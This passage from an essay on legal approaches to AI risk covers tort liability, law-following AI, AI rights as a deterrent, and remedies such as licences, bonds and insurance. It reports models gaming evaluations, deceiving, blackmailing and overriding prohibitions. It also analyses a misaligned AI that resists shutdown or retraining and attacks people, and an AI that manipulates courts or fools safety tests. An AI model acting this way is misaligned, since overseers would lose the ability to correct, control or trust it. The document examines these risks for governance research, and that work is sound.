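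This has a great advantage over waiting because it works before the catastrophe, while there is still a court and a solvent defendant. But a company with 300 cannot pay 10,000 either. The award is also 2,000 times the harm, and the judges who upheld the Jacques' $100,000 accepted the ratio in that case only because $1 did not measure the real injury. A court would also have to accept that the 1 in 10,000 figure is roughly right, although the catastrophe has never happened.

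Developers could also prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. If the company in the example makes near misses half as likely, its expected payment falls to 50, while the expected loss from a catastrophe stays at 100. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would give a lot of weight to whether measures that prevent the smaller harm also reduce the larger one. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he adds that liability works poorly for risks that are unlikely to produce any warning. He also doesn't think a leading developer should have to pay for harm that its rivals cause by rushing to catch up.

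Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, nevertheless prefers liability to a system based mainly on regulation. He was replying to three writers who thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. One of them, Ketan Ramakrishnan, has since helped develop a proposal that relies less on what happens after an AI breaks the law.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

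In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require AI agents to refuse to act illegally, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would serve its user loyally within the law but refuse illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. They point out that current models can already read laws in ordinary language, whereas earlier scholars often imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. A future agent could look up the relevant law, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

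They present this as a complement to liability in places where lawsuits are a weak safeguard, such as government offices whose staff are often immune from suit. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that an agent designed only to do what its user intends would lack many of the reasons people have to obey the law, such as fear of prison, disgrace or the unpleasantness of litigation. If a law-following design worked, the five conditions would matter little, because the agent would not make the wrongful crossing.

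Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the proposal is legally workable but doubts that it can be engineered. Developers do not know how to make an AI reliably internalize any constraint, and O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that obedience to law would be easier to instil than good values. An agent might learn to obey the law while people were checking and stop when oversight weakened. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which capable models recognized that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass. In experiments by Anthropic, agents resorted to deception and blackmail without being told to, and they often overrode explicit prohibitions. These results suggest that telling an AI where a boundary is does not ensure that it will respect it.

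Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may find a way round the wording, like the drone operator who films a garden from 201 feet. If it follows the spirit instead, it has to work out what each law is for, which brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. This objection oversimplifies a little. Judges also disagree about what laws are for, but a legal system has a procedure for settling such disagreements, which O'Keefe and colleagues count as one of the law's advantages over morality.

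Nuisance law also makes it unclear what a law-following agent should do. Such an agent would plainly refuse to haul a mobile home across the Jacques' field. But the cement plant in *Boomer* was committing a nuisance, and the court let it continue once it had paid damages. An agent running that plant could treat the dust as illegal and shut down, or treat the damages as a price and carry on. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize core parts of constitutional and criminal law, where this ambiguity is less common. An agent that followed only those parts would leave most boundary disputes between neighbours to be settled afterwards, as they are now.

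### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin by imagining AIs that can carry out long plans and have different goals from people. Under present law, such an AI belongs to its developer. If it shares only 40% of the developer's goals, the developer will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI cannot achieve its own goals after someone has switched it off or reprogrammed it, so it has a reason to resist. Threats of punishment do little to deter it because it already expects to be shut down, which makes it almost completely judgment-proof.

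Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. These invented payoffs show the structure:

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3 each | AI 0, people 4 |
| AI attacks | AI 4, people 0 | 1 each |

A contract not to attack would not help, because if the AI broke it and won, nobody would be left to sue. Salib and Goldstein also think that giving AIs a right not to be switched off would not be enough, because people could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable.

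They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue in tort, which are the basic private-law rights that companies have. An AI could then trade with people, for instance by supplying a cancer cure in return for computing power. Courts can enforce ordinary bargains like this, and each one makes both sides a little better off. If trade is worth 5 to each side for as long as peace lasts, mutual peace in the table is worth 8 each. Attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 4, so neither side gains by starting a war. But trade does not guarantee peace, because mutual attack also remains stable: keeping the peace while under attack is worth 0, and fighting back is worth 1.

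Salib and Goldstein argue that courts could also deter an AI with fines, much as they deter companies, because the rights would let it have wealth and contracts to lose. They accept that the AI might use its wealth to become more powerful, but expect the incentives for peace to outweigh this danger.

Their model is about AIs that are at least moderately powerful, since a weak one would be no threat. The argument also holds only up to some level of power. An AI gains more from peace than from war only if it would lose a lot by fighting and people still have something to offer. If it could win with almost no losses and gain 20 by taking everything, the 8 it would gain from peaceful trade would not deter it from fighting.

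Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to offer for longer than many expect, even if AIs become better at every task. Suppose an AI could inspect a warehouse in an hour, but could earn 1,000 by spending that hour on research. If a person will do the inspection for 200, the AI is 800 better off hiring them. This gives the AI a good reason to hire people instead of doing their work itself, but little reason to leave them their land and energy, which could be worth more to it than their labour.

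Hernandez Delgado describes a more cautious arrangement, drafted by Weil, in which trusted people would make enforceable contracts on an AI's behalf and promise to pass the benefits on to it. The AI would have a reason to behave well without having rights of its own. But it could not sue if these people broke their promise, so it would have to believe them.

### A defendant stronger than the court

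Sceptics object that this approach assumes courts can control the AI. A ruling binds people because sheriffs, banks and officials enforce it. An AI that could overpower them would obey a judgment only if it chose to. Informal pressure would not replace enforcement, because it works in close-knit groups whose members need one another's goodwill.

An AI that could persuade the judge might not need force. The Texas Supreme Court refused to let owners recover for gas drained by fracturing, partly because the facts were hidden under miles of rock and courts are badly equipped to value the loss. In a dispute over technology that only the AI understood, a court might have to rely on the AI's account, or on experts who had learned the subject from it. The AI could then win every case and appear entirely law-abiding.

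Sceptics also doubt that any finite list of prohibitions would keep people alive. The Fontainebleau hotel broke no law by shading its neighbour's pool. An AI that put enough solar panels into orbit could dim the sun over every farm on Earth without entering anybody's property. Legislators could ban that, but a system good at finding plans would look for another plan they had not thought of.

Courts ordinarily fill the gaps in such lists as new cases arise, but that works only if people survive the first case and the defendant accepts the result. Speed makes the problem worse because rules that treat an owner's long silence as consent are fair only if the owner had time to notice and object, and a fast enough AI might finish before anyone had done either.

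These objections are very strong against relying on courts to restrain an AI that has already escaped human control, but weaker against using courts earlier. Weil's punitive damages are meant to deter companies that are still deciding what to build, and those companies have money and reputations to lose and directors who want to stay out of court.

### What could repair the process?

Lawyers already have ways to deal with defendants who are poor, dangerous or quick. Each restores some of the five conditions:

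| Repair | What it restores | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| An injunction before the crossing | Protection against harm that nobody can repair | Someone learning of the plan, and a defendant who obeys |
| A licence | The same protection, and a known operator | Tests that the AI cannot fool |
| A bond | The ability to pay | A large enough sum, held where the AI cannot reach it |
| Compulsory insurance | The ability to pay, and sometimes a reason to take care | Insurers who can tell careful operators from careless ones |
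| Faster courts using AI | Rulings that arrive in time | Good evidence, and judges that the defendant cannot manipulate |

An advance injunction suits crossings that are easy to foresee, such as a crane that will swing over a roof next month. A court can fine or jail company managers who ignore the order, so they have a strong reason to stop the AI if they still can.

Regulators can license an AI agent without predicting a particular crossing. Hernandez Delgado's model is the Spanish investment fund, which needs official approval before it can operate even though it is not a legal person. An AI agent could likewise need a certificate, and its operator might have to apply for a new one after retraining it or noticing a jump in its abilities. Regulators could withdraw the agent's access to computing power if it repeatedly tried to break the law. A licence could also require the operator to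 keep records, which would help with detection. But officials can set only the requirements they know enough to devise, and an AI that behaves well only during tests would pass.

A bond is money that the operator sets aside in advance. Hernandez Delgado suggests a separate fund for each agent, perhaps of revenue or prepaid computing power, from which a court could collect damages. In the example with a 10% chance of detection, adding a bond of 700 to assets of 300 would raise the most the defendant could expect to pay from 30 to 100, which is enough. Shavell warns that such requirements shut out some people who should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars in an accident, but the accident could be so unlikely that the expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring owners to have assets of $2 million would exclude some who could afford to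 pay the expected losses. Shutting out small operators may be acceptable for the most dangerous AI systems, but it would also leave only a few very large companies able to operate them.

Insurance avoids much of that problem, since an operator needs only enough to pay the premium. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and tends to weaken care when they cannot. In his earlier nuclear example, a company worth $200 million has to buy a $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its staff, the company may spend less on training, since the policy will pay for an accident. Without the policy,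 an accident would put the company's own $200 million at risk.

Cyber insurance is a similar market, and Lawfare's workshop report says that it does not seem to have done much to improve cybersecurity. The report adds that it is too early to know whether AI insurers will gather better data. Combining insurance with Weil's punitive damages could also be difficult in the United States, where the law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages. Unless legislators allowed such insurance, the defendant with 300 would still be unable to pay the 10,000.

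AI could make courts much faster. Models already predict many rulings well, and they could search records and draft decisions in minutes. But the delay in *Causby* came partly from missing facts about the flights, which a faster judge would also have needed. Other harms take time to appear, such as the harm from lead building up in a field.

A court might also need an AI about as capable as the defendant to check the defendant's evidence. If the same company built both, or trained them in similar ways, the court's AI could share the defendant's blind spots, or even its aims. A human judge could ask several unrelated systems and look for disagreement. That would catch some errors, but the judge would still have to decide which system to believe.
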